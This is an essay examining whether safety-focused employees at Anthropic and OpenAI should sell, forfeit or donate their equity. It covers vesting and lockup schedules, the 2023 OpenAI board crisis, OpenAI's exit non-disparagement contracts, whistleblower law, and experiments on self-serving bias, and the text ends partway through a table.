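# Should safety-concerned AI lab employees divest or donate their lab equity?

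## What lab equity is and what its holder can do with it

Companies that build advanced AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI, pay their staff partly in equity, which is an ownership stake in the company or a right to share in its value. Some of these employees took the job because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they test models for danger or try to make them safer. Some people in and around the AI safety field want these safety staff to refuse their equity, sell it or give it away, so that nobody who judges a model profits from its release. Others reply that holding equity creates only a small bias, and that staff can do a lot of good by keeping it and donating the money later.

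Suppose an evaluator at Anthropic owns 100,000 shares. Her team's test results for a new model are ambiguous, and she has to tell management whether it is safe to release. At $83 a share, Anthropic's IPO price in November 2026, her stake is worth $8.3 million. If she advises a delay and the stock falls 5 percent in response, she loses $415,000. She might well give the same advice without the shares, but neither she nor her colleagues can easily check that.

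Her holding is modest by the company's standards. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly had a combined $232 billion in equity at the listing, according to Compton's *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (2026). That averages about $44 million each, but holdings vary widely, and around 400 workers had more than $100 million, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Creates About 5,100 Paper Millionaires* (2026).

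### How staff come to own stock

Employees usually receive equity as a grant that vests, meaning that it becomes theirs over time as they stay at the company. A common Silicon Valley schedule runs for four years, with nothing vesting in the first twelve months and regular instalments after that. On this schedule, an employee who is granted 40,000 shares and resigns after two years keeps 20,000 and loses the rest. The grant may be stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a price fixed in advance, or restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once certain conditions are met. Employers often add new grants over the years, so an employee who gets rid of every vested share can be a shareholder again a few months later.

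Until OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a nonprofit controlled the business, and employees received profit participation units instead of shares. Each unit was a right to a portion of future profits. It gave the holder no ownership of the company and none of the voting rights that ordinary shares normally carry. OpenAI's structure also capped what investors and staff could earn, whereas an ordinary share has no ceiling on its value. Since OpenAI had no profits to distribute, a unit was in practice worth whatever an investor would pay for it in a sale that OpenAI chose to organise. Holders still got richer when the company's valuation rose, so their incentive was much the same as with shares, but they depended more on OpenAI to turn their units into money.

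Voting rights can also be separate from a financial stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before it sells stock to the public, describes a Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. Class E carries votes on a few matters but no economic rights, so it gives its holder no reason to care about the share price. Employees' financial stake comes from the ordinary Class A stock and from the options and units that convert into it.

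### Two ways a stake can distort a safety decision

A person has a conflict of interest when the prospect of private gain may interfere with the judgment her role requires. A judge who owns shares in a defendant company has a conflict of interest even if she rules fairly, because the term describes her position, not her conduct.

One worry is that equity may bias the evaluator's beliefs. Because she wants the model to be safe, she reads an ambiguous test charitably or stops looking a day too early. She then honestly reports a mistaken conclusion. People disagree about how strongly equity sways judgment in this way, and the dispute over the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic was largely about this question.

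The other worry applies even if she makes no mistake. Suppose she judges the risk perfectly. Release has a 99 percent chance of adding $500,000 to the value of her shares, and a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm to the public and making her shares worthless. Her expected gain is about $495,000 and her expected loss is $83,000 (1 percent of her $8.3 million in shares), so release is an excellent bet for her financially. The public's expected loss is $1 billion. Her financial interest conflicts with the good of the world, and thinking more carefully about the evidence will not change that. Unless she cares enough about other people to ignore the money, as many safety staff surely do, somebody has to change the payoffs.

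Anthropic has applied this reasoning to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors. It intends the trust to consist of "financially disinterested trustees", but the people who test its models receive stock as part of their pay. The difference is partly defensible, since a trustee's main job is to be independent and Anthropic has to hire researchers away from rivals that also pay in stock. Still, if a financial stake matters for trustees who appoint directors, it's hard to see why it wouldn't matter for researchers whose test results those directors read.

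Getting rid of lab stock removes only one source of pressure on an employee, though at current share prices probably a large one. An evaluator with no shares still draws a salary, has friends at the lab and would like to be promoted.

### Refusing, forfeiting, selling, donating, holding

An employee can refuse the grant before it starts. She then has no exposure to the share price, but she also has no extra money to donate unless she persuades the company to pay her more in cash. The value of the refused equity stays with the other shareholders, who each own a slightly larger part of the company than if she had accepted.

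Forfeiting means giving up equity she already has for nothing in return. Anyone who resigns before her grant has fully vested forfeits the unvested part. Forfeiting vested stock ends her financial exposure to the company, as a sale would, but leaves her no proceeds to donate. If she can sell, forfeiting has little advantage except that nobody can accuse her of having profited. It makes more sense if she cannot sell, or if she is unwilling to accept a condition the company sets for keeping the stock, such as the one OpenAI once included in its exit contracts.

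A holder who sells her shares has divested. The later price no longer affects her, and she can give away the after-tax cash the same week. But people tend to sell only part of their equity. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the listing for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued 80 percent of the founders' equity at $112 billion at the listing price, which implies an average of about $20 billion per founder. They therefore sold between one and two percent of their equity, which hardly changed their incentives. An ordinary employee who sells everything she can has a milder version of the problem, because the value of her unvested stock still depends on the share price.

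A pledge is a promise to give later. If it isn't legally binding, an evaluator who pledges her shares still owns them, can change her mind, and has the same financial stake in Anthropic as before. If she instead gives the shares to a donor-advised fund, she gives up ownership and can no longer profit from them personally. She keeps only the right to advise which charities receive the money, with no deadline for paying it out. Until the fund sells the shares, its budget rises and falls with Anthropic's share price, so she still has a reason to want the price high if she cares about what that budget will buy. Anthropic's donation match, under which the company adds shares of its own to those that staff donate, increases both the amount set aside for charity and this remaining interest in the share price.

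By default, the evaluator holds her shares. She stays fully exposed to the company, and the money she has available for giving rises and falls with its value. The usual argument for holding is growth, and at Anthropic it has so far been a good one, but the shares can also fall. Her 100,000 shares were worth $11.15 million at the first public trade on November 19, 2026, and $8.19 million on November 24, going by the closing price that Novaknown gave. Pau noted in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that stock in Cerebras, a chip maker that had listed about six months earlier, fell sharply and employees who kept their shares lost out.

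### What Anthropic's staff could do before the listing

For most of Anthropic's existence, its employees had many of these options only in theory. A private company's shares have no public market, and its contracts with staff usually restrict private sales. Anthropic's contracts generally barred employees from selling their stock or borrowing against it, the obvious way to raise cash for a donation without a sale.

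The main exception was the tender offer, in which the company lets staff sell some of their shares to chosen buyers. In early 2026 Anthropic's staff sold about $5 billion of stock this way, with a limit of $10 million per person. An employee with $50 million in shares could therefore divest at most a fifth of them.

Many employees sold less than they were allowed to. Bloomberg's *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation* reports that they sold less than the $6 billion in shares that investors had wanted to buy, because they were holding their shares for the coming listing. This is some evidence that most staff who could divest preferred not to, though the cap must also have limited sales by the richest of them. Anthropic's valuation rose from $350 billion to about $1.5 trillion by November. Each old share gained proportionally less than that because the company issued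 new ones, but anyone who sold early in the year to free her judgment still gave up a large gain.

The charitable funding platform Manifund had proposed a way around the restrictions. In the equity swap that Manifund (2025) described, an Anthropic employee who wants to donate now trades places with an outside donor who has cash and would like exposure to Anthropic. The worked example goes as follows:

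- Alice, an employee, wants to give $100,000 to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. She puts in $25,000 of stock, at a company valuation of $60 billion, and Anthropic's match brings the total to $100,000, or about 1,200 shares.
- Dave, the outside donor, puts in $100,000 in cash.
- They swap. Alice sends the cash to MATS at once, and Dave gets the say over the shares.
- If the stock is worth five times as much when Anthropic lists, Dave has the shares sold and directs $500,000 to a charity of his choice.

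The money on both sides of the swap stays charitable, so Dave does not personally keep any gain. Alice can direct money to her causes sooner, and Dave's giving takes on the exposure to the share price. Manifund gave several reasons why Alice might want this even if she expects the stock to rise. Some opportunities may be gone later, her causes may have far more money after a listing, and by 2028 she may care about different things. The swap would also have made her somewhat more independent, since her charitable giving would no longer have depended on the price of those shares.

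The arrangement needed Anthropic's cooperation, but by April 2025 the company was not very interested and was pursuing a different one with donor-advised funds. In hindsight the example was conservative. The company's valuation had risen about twenty-five-fold from $60 billion by the time it listed, so Dave's charities would have gained a great deal from the trade, and Alice's would have had $100,000 in 2025, when money was perhaps harder to get.

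### What Anthropic's staff can do now

Anthropic set its listing price of $83 on November 18, 2026, and trading began the next day. Most holders are under a lockup, a period after a listing during which insiders may not sell most of their shares. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that it lasts up to 180 days, which takes it to May 17, 2027 at the latest. It may end sooner, after the company publishes its results for the first quarter of 2027. The founders' lockup lasts up to 365 days, to November 2027, with a possible earlier end after the third-quarter results and a partial release around the 180-day mark.

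No law imposes these periods. In the standard wording that the law firm Cooley reproduces in *Shares eligible for future sale*, directors, officers and nearly all other holders promise the underwriters, the banks that run the offering, not to sell for 180 days without written consent. The terms are therefore negotiable, and Anthropic's lockup opens in stages:

| Date | What becomes eligible for sale |
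| --- | --- |
| First trading day | Up to 315 million shares of current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million shares |
| January 5, 2027 | Up to 303 million shares |
| January 19, 2027 | Up to 353 million shares |
| February 2, 2027 | Up to 353 million shares |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | About 1.7 billion shares |

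These figures come from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the first-day release was capped at 10 percent of everything the group held under lockup. If the company divided that in proportion to holdings, the evaluator with 100,000 locked shares could have sold 10,000 of them. It is less clear how much she could sell on the later dates, because those blocks also include Class N stock, which belongs mainly to Anthropic's business partners. Pollard found that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring, so donating early does not avoid the lockup.

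US securities law forbids insiders to trade on important information that the public lacks. A safety evaluator who has just watched a flagship model fail its tests has such information, so she can't sell that week. The usual solution is to adopt a trading plan while she has no such information, with dates or prices fixed in advance. The plan also helps if she worries about her own judgment, because she no longer decides from month to month whether to stay invested.

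### What OpenAI's staff can sell

OpenAI was still preparing to list in early December 2026 (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026). It had filed confidentially for a listing in June without announcing a date (李, *IPO前再套现*). Its employees therefore have no public market for their shares and no lockup to wait out, and depend on tender offers to sell.

These sales have been large. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), listed one of $1.5 billion in 2024, one of $6.6 billion in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion, and one of about $7 billion that became public in August 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. In the most recent sale, OpenAI itself bought the shares from current and former employees, whereas it had earlier brought in outside investors. Some staff also sell in separate private deals, but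 OpenAI restricts transfers without its consent. In practice, an OpenAI evaluator who decides to divest must wait until the company offers to let her sell, and she does not choose the price or the date.

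## OpenAI in 2023 and 2024: equity, loyalty and freedom to speak

OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, during a tender offer in which staff could sell their stock. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital had offered to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, at a valuation of $86 billion. If current employees had sold all of it, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. The offer was due to end in early December, and nobody had been paid yet. Fortune (2023) described the deal as "as good as dead" unless Altman returned.

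The directors sat on the board of a nonprofit, and their job was to put OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity ahead of its investors' profits. The only reason they gave publicly for firing Altman was that he had not been consistently candid with them. On the Monday, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling on every director to resign and on the board to reinstate Altman, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The signers said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had assured them it had jobs for them all. By Tuesday, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023), at least 725 employees had signed, or 94 percent of the staff.

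Altman was chief executive again by late Tuesday night. The Information then reported that the share sale was back on track at the same valuation, and it went through early in 2024.

### Did they sign for the money?

In the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, said that employees naturally wanted Altman back because they all had a financial interest in the for-profit business. Later interviews by Business Insider partly support her. According to Wccftech, a former employee described the threat to join Microsoft as a bluff, and most staff did not want to work there. Best of AI, summarising the same interviews, listed the millions of dollars in equity at stake as a significant factor and added that Microsoft's verbal promise to match people's pay seemed unlikely to hold for their equity. So signing was the best way for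 employees to protect their money, as long as the board gave in, and not an offer to sacrifice it for Altman.

Employees would also have signed for several other reasons. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, discussed them six months later in *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), an episode of The TED AI Show. She said staff heard early on that either Altman would return immediately with a board of his choosing or the company would collapse. Some wanted to save it because they were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, and others because they loved their team or cared about the work. She also thought that many were scared to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Toner lost her board seat in the affair, so she had some reason to prefer explanations in which the staff did not simply disagree with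 her, but even she treated money as one motive among several.

Individual signers testified in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to fire Altman and then signed the letter to get him back. He testified that he signed to try to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In a deposition in October 2025, he said he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth.

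Mira Murati, the technology chief, also signed. She testified that Altman had created chaos and at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Yet she wanted him back because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board had not followed a trustworthy process (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026). Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

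Personal loyalty to Altman can't explain why Sutskever or Murati signed, and Campbell cited safety as the reason. But all three described their motives years later and in public, where few people would volunteer that they signed for the money.

Employees were also under pressure to sign. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who fired Altman, testified that the board heard that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, were phoning employees about "an evil coup". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who refused to sign, has said that colleagues pressed people to sign. He agreed that the board should resign, but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace it. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi pointed out how many of the few holdouts were gone six months later. They may have left because they felt unwelcome, or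 because of the same doubts that had kept them from signing.

These motives also reinforced each other. An engineer with $2 million in profit participation units might not care who runs OpenAI. If 50 colleagues threaten to quit, she can ignore them. If 500 do, she expects the company to collapse and her units to become worthless, so she signs too, which makes the threat slightly more credible to the next person. Her fear of collapse is largely about money, but a colleague with no units who loves his job would behave the same way.

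Comparing whether staff with large vested holdings signed more readily than recent hires with none would help separate the two, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. With 94 percent signing, there wasn't much room for a difference. OpenAI had also been hiring quickly, so many signers may have had little to sell in December. That counts against the tender offer as the whole explanation, though new hires also had unvested units to lose.

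The episode is better evidence about the company as a whole than about anyone's motives. Three of the four directors who fired Altman were outsiders with no equity. The firing threatened the wealth of nearly every employee, and the staff overturned it within five days. Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, could face the same difficulty if the directors they elect dismiss a popular chief executive.

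### How the exit contract worked

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed that OpenAI made people who left choose between their vested equity and their freedom to criticise the company. The contract is easiest to follow from the papers that OpenAI (2024) sent to staff who resigned. Take a safety researcher who leaves with $2 million in vested units:

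1. Her units stop vesting on her last day. OpenAI informs her that she must sign a release within 60 days to keep the vested ones, under a clause in the grant agreements she accepted when she received them.
2. She then gets the release itself, which becomes void if she doesn't sign it within seven days.
3. If she signs, she gives up nearly every legal claim she might have against OpenAI, including claims over retaliation for whistleblowing. She also promises not to make disparaging statements in a way calculated to harm its reputation. The promise has no end date and no general exception for statements that are true. She may still report to a government agency, but she waives any money she could receive for doing so.
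4. She must keep the terms secret from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family.
5. If she breaks these promises, OpenAI can recover the units from her, along with damages and its legal costs.

In return she keeps the units she has already earned. A company that wants a departing employee's silence would normally have to offer her something extra, such as severance pay, which she could turn down and be no worse off.

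A second Vox report drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, OpenAI replied that failing to sign could affect the person's equity. Another refused the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then changed tactics and warned him that he would be unable to take part in future tender offers. This threat was nearly as serious as cancelling his equity, because a former employee excluded from those sales might never receive any money for his shares, however valuable they were.

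The contract created a problem separate from bias. Even a former employee who judged the danger correctly can't tell the public about it without risking her savings if she has signed this release.

Divesting could in principle solve both. If the researcher had sold all her vested units before resigning, she could have refused to sign at no cost. But she could neither sell her units nor give them to charity without OpenAI's cooperation, so the company that wanted her silence also controlled whether she could escape the threat. Selling after signing would have helped less, because she would still have been bound by the promise and liable for damages if she broke it.

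### Altman's apology and the withdrawal

Altman responded on May 18, the day after Piper's first report. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote, according to Business Insider. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* quotes him as saying he "did not know this was happening" and should have.

Four days later Vox published incorporation documents with his signature, dated April 10, 2023, for the holding company that handled employees' equity. Several passages gave OpenAI almost unlimited discretion to take back former employees' units or stop them from selling. Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, had signed the exit letter with the 60-day condition. He told employees that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for the delay.

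Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. But it makes his ignorance harder to excuse, because the power to take back equity was written into the basic documents of the company that held the equity. Other people at OpenAI clearly knew, since they were citing the rule to employees who hesitated to sign.

On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the non-disparagement agreement. It released most of them from the agreement and removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers. OpenAI may well have been telling the truth about never cancelling units, since most people gave in and signed, which left it little need to cancel any. One former employee noticed that OpenAI had freed him to criticise it but not to acknowledge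 that the ban had ever existed, and he had to write to its HR department for permission to mention it.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle human-level AI responsibly. He refused to sign the release so that he could criticise the company later. He expected this to lose him his units, which he estimated made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, but he kept them because OpenAI's May memo also covered people who had refused to sign.

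Commenters on AI safety forums debated whether this sacrifice made sense when someone could instead sign, sell the equity and donate the money. One argued that most leavers would be giving up money for the freedom to post criticism that very few people would care about. In this commenter's view, even Kokotajlo had not revealed much about safety that the world needed to know, and most of the criticism of OpenAI was about the contracts themselves. Another commenter, who had family money and cared about humanity's future, admitted that he would probably have signed.

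The point about the contracts is a good argument for refusing. Kokotajlo's refusal helped make them public, and within weeks OpenAI had released most of its former staff from the ban. A donation of a few million dollars probably wouldn't have achieved as much. But he couldn't have counted on that result, and a tenth person to refuse would have added only what she herself had to say.

Signing also has a drawback that a donation can't make up for. When a former safety researcher praises OpenAI or says nothing, listeners want to know whether she is free to criticize the company, and the release barred her from telling them. Her donation would not have been guaranteed either, because she would have needed OpenAI's permission to join a sale before she had any cash to give.

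After OpenAI dropped the threat, holding its equity did not keep everyone quiet. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief supporting Musk's side in his lawsuit. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. Some of the twelve had moved to Anthropic, a competitor. There is also no way to know how many shareholders stayed out of the case to protect their savings. Still, Markov's example suggests that threatening to take equity away as punishment can silence people whom an ordinary financial interest would not.

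### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo was one of thirteen people who published an open letter on June 4, 2024, under the title *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported. All the current OpenAI employees among them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

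1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not retaliate for such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. It will set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
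4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The word "hindering" covers excluding someone from a tender offer as well as cancelling her units. The signatories wanted companies to stop using equity as leverage, and did not ask safety staff to give theirs up.

Platformer complained that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. This is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence that OpenAI was dangerous. It does less to undermine the proposals, because people bound by confidentiality agreements can't easily supply the details that would show why the agreements are harmful.

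### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too. During the OpenAI scandal, an Anthropic employee wrote that he had checked his contract and found no such clause. Another commenter pointed out that this was weak reassurance, because OpenAI's staff had not seen their agreement until they left.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had put non-disparagement terms into its severance agreements by default, and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity and had started removing them in June because they conflicted with its mission. He also said that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

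If this account is complete, Anthropic's practice was much milder than OpenAI's. Departing employees who refused the terms gave up severance pay but kept the stock they had earned. But those who had already signed were relying on the company's promise not to enforce the agreements, and McCandlish conceded that some of the older agreements had been unclear about whether signers could mention them.

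### Whistleblower law in 2026

Since January 1, 2026, the California law SB 53 has prohibited developers of the largest AI models from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic dangers, and from punishing them for it. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial, or that the company has violated SB 53. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

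SB 53 protects an evaluator who takes alarming test results to the attorney general, but it has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who comes across the same results would have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. It also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or the public, so it would not have protected Kokotajlo for publishing his criticisms even if it had been in force at the time.

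European law goes further in both respects. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The directive protects former workers as well as current ones, and it allows them to go public in some circumstances, such as when authorities have failed to act on a report. It is mainly useful to staff in the companies' European offices.

Even under a good law, a former employee might spend years in litigation or arbitration before recovering the value of a sale that her company had blocked. The freedom to sell vested shares without the company's help is a simpler protection. Anthropic's staff will have it once their lockup ends, but OpenAI's staff still lack it.

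## Does equity bias safety staff? The dispute over Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, where he wrote about how advanced AI might take power from humans. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the document that sets the character and values of Claude, its AI model. Parts of his announcement, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), read like a case against taking the job. Carlsmith gave a double-digit probability that the technology Anthropic is building destroys humanity's future. He thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race even if its competitors stayed in.

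Carlsmith still planned to take Anthropic equity. He said he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or watch its stock fall, but admitted that some risk of distorted incentives would remain.

Adam Scholl challenged him about this on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers argue. Scholl thought that anyone taking such a job should first make sure they won't lose huge sums by concluding that a model is unsafe. He had argued more generally in *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity* (2024) that nearly everyone an AI company trusts to sound the alarm would lose money by doing so, and that the company could prevent this by paying them in cash. Scholl had also raised the issue with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not plan to sell all her equity, that the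 decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights (*All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*).

The conflict could still arise in Carlsmith's new job, even though the job was not risk evaluation in the narrow sense. He might come to think, for example, that Claude should refuse to work unsupervised for days inside a customer's systems. Customers would probably pay less for such a model, and he would own shares in the company that lost the revenue.

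### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith agreed that he had a conflict of interest and that equity could distort both his beliefs and his motives. He wrote that refusing the equity would do much to solve both problems, although fear of losing a cash salary can create similar biases. He saw some value in showing outsiders that he had no stake, but he cared more about whether his judgment was in fact distorted.

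He weighed this against the amount of money, which he was not willing to turn down casually. He could donate a lot of it. He guessed that many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, should be glad on balance that various Anthropic employees had not refused their equity, though this depended on how much they gave and to whom. He also wanted some of the money for himself, for security, freedom in later career choices, his own projects, his family, and perhaps raising children. He was unusually candid in saying so, but his admission also partly supports Scholl's point, because a person who has plans for the money has more to lose.

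Carlsmith provisionally decided to accept the equity, keep discussing the question with colleagues and friends, and divest or give it up if his role or the wider situation changed.

The problem with this plan is that when Carlsmith reviews the decision later, he will already own the shares and will have spent months among colleagues who own them too. Divesting would also mean giving up more money, because a grant from 2025 is probably worth several times what it was when he accepted it. It would have helped if he had written down in advance what would make him divest. In the comments on his post, Michael Dickens asked him a similar question about what conditions would make it right for Anthropic to drop out of the race. A written answer to either question would let other people check later whether his standard had changed.

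### Drake Thomas's defence

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee with equity, more confidently defended keeping his. He thought his shares barely affected his decisions and that the good he could do with the money was worth whatever bias remained. He had already made a legally binding pledge to give half of them to charity, and argued that the pledge added little bias because he would want other donors at Anthropic to have more money even without it.

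Thomas said that when he argued inside Anthropic for commercially costly measures, he did not notice his equity influencing him at all. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so failing to notice a bias is weak evidence that it is absent. This seems right, and Thomas granted that outsiders were entitled to doubt him. His behaviour is better evidence than his introspection, because he did argue for costly measures, but nobody can observe what else he might have argued for if he had owned no equity.

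His point can be made more strongly. One employee among thousands rarely decides anything, so speaking up costs him very little money in expectation. If the evaluator who would lose $415,000 from a delayed Anthropic model raises the chance of a delay by one percentage point, her expected loss is only $4,150. If management always follows her recommendation, recommending a delay costs her the full $415,000. The financial reason to worry about equity is therefore much weaker for an ordinary researcher than for the few people whose judgment determines whether a model is released, so Scholl had good reason to focus on risk evaluators.

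Thomas also argued that his social and professional surroundings distorted his thinking far more than money did, and guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco had ten times the effect on how a person approaches these questions. Even if he is right, the smaller bias from money can still do harm, and a company can change an employee's pay more easily than her friends. The two biases also overlap. If nearly all of her colleagues hold stock, part of the social pressure she feels comes from their equity. Another commenter sensibly concluded that safety staff should refuse the equity and also plan how to resist their colleagues' views.

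His remaining evidence was that he put little effort into reducing his taxes. He argued that he would have tried harder if he cared much about the value of his shares. This is better evidence of how he likes to spend his time than of whether he is biased, because bias takes no effort. Tax planning is also a poor measure of greed, since someone else in the thread had spent a lot of time that year on tax and donation planning, and on helping colleagues with theirs, in order to give more away.

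### What experiments have found

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people notice when their interests affect their judgment. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) randomly assigned participants to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same case file and predicted what a judge would award, with a cash bonus for accuracy, before they tried to negotiate a settlement.

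When participants learned their role before reading the file, the plaintiff's prediction was on average about $18,600 higher than the defendant's, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When participants learned their role only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6 percent failed to settle. Much of the bias therefore arose while people were reading the evidence, even though they would have earned more by being accurate. A lab evaluator who holds equity is like the first group, since she knows which result is good for her shares before she opens the test logs.

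Babcock and Loewenstein later reported that asking participants to list the weaknesses of their own case shrank the gap from about $21,800 to about $4,700, while warning them about the bias did not shrink it. So Carlsmith's awareness of the problem probably protects him less than routinely writing out the best argument against each of his conclusions would.

These experiments also support Thomas's argument. The participants had only a few dollars at stake, and they had been assigned a side, which may have mattered as much as the money. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described giving 139 professional auditors ambiguous accounts to judge. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30 percent more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor. The experiment involved no stock, and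 an evaluator who gives up her shares still works for the company whose model she is judging. That alone may bias her.

Disclosing the conflict, as Carlsmith did, may not fix it either. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had participants guess the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars closely suggested a figure:

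| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Advisers exaggerated more after disclosing their incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Managers at a lab are better placed to judge advice because they can inspect the test data themselves. Still, the result is a reason not to treat disclosing one's shares as a substitute for selling them.

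Nobody appears to have published a study measuring any of these effects in AI lab staff. A lab could run one fairly cheaply by asking evaluators with large, small and no equity holdings to judge the same borderline test results. Without such a study, it is reasonable to expect equity to cause some bias, but any estimate of how much at Anthropic or OpenAI is a guess.

### Looking independent

Thomas had considered irrevocably giving up all his equity. He thought it might be useful in a crisis for Anthropic to have at least one employee whom nobody could suspect of being biased by equity, though he didn't expect giving it up to improve his judgment. Another commenter thought this mattered more for Carlsmith, who seemed more likely to end up in a role where outsiders would need to trust him. Thomas agreed that Carlsmith perhaps should have refused the equity for that reason.

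Researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows how giving up equity can make a warning more credible. In his resignation post, he warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and insisted that this was not a marketing stunt. As Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026), he had left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and he pointed out that he no longer gained anything from a higher Anthropic valuation. This directly answers the common objection that AI companies' warnings are advertising for a powerful product. He was not fully independent, because he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but a warning about the whole industry is not an obvious way to raise the value of OpenAI shares.

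Colleagues may find an employee's warning more persuasive if she holds shares. One commenter imagined an employee telling colleagues that a delay would hurt her equity as much as theirs, but that they should delay anyway. A commenter on Scholl's earlier post called this the strongest objection he knew to paying evaluators in cash, though he still favoured doing so. He added that colleagues may feel more loyalty to an evaluator whom the company treats like everyone else.

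Some invented numbers show what is right about the objection and what it leaves out. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and everyone knows how often each evaluator raises the alarm:

| | Evaluator without shares | Evaluator with shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warns about a dangerous model | 80% | 60% |
| Warns about a safe model | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of danger after her warning | 47% | 77% |
| Chance of danger after her approval | 2.4% | 4.3% |

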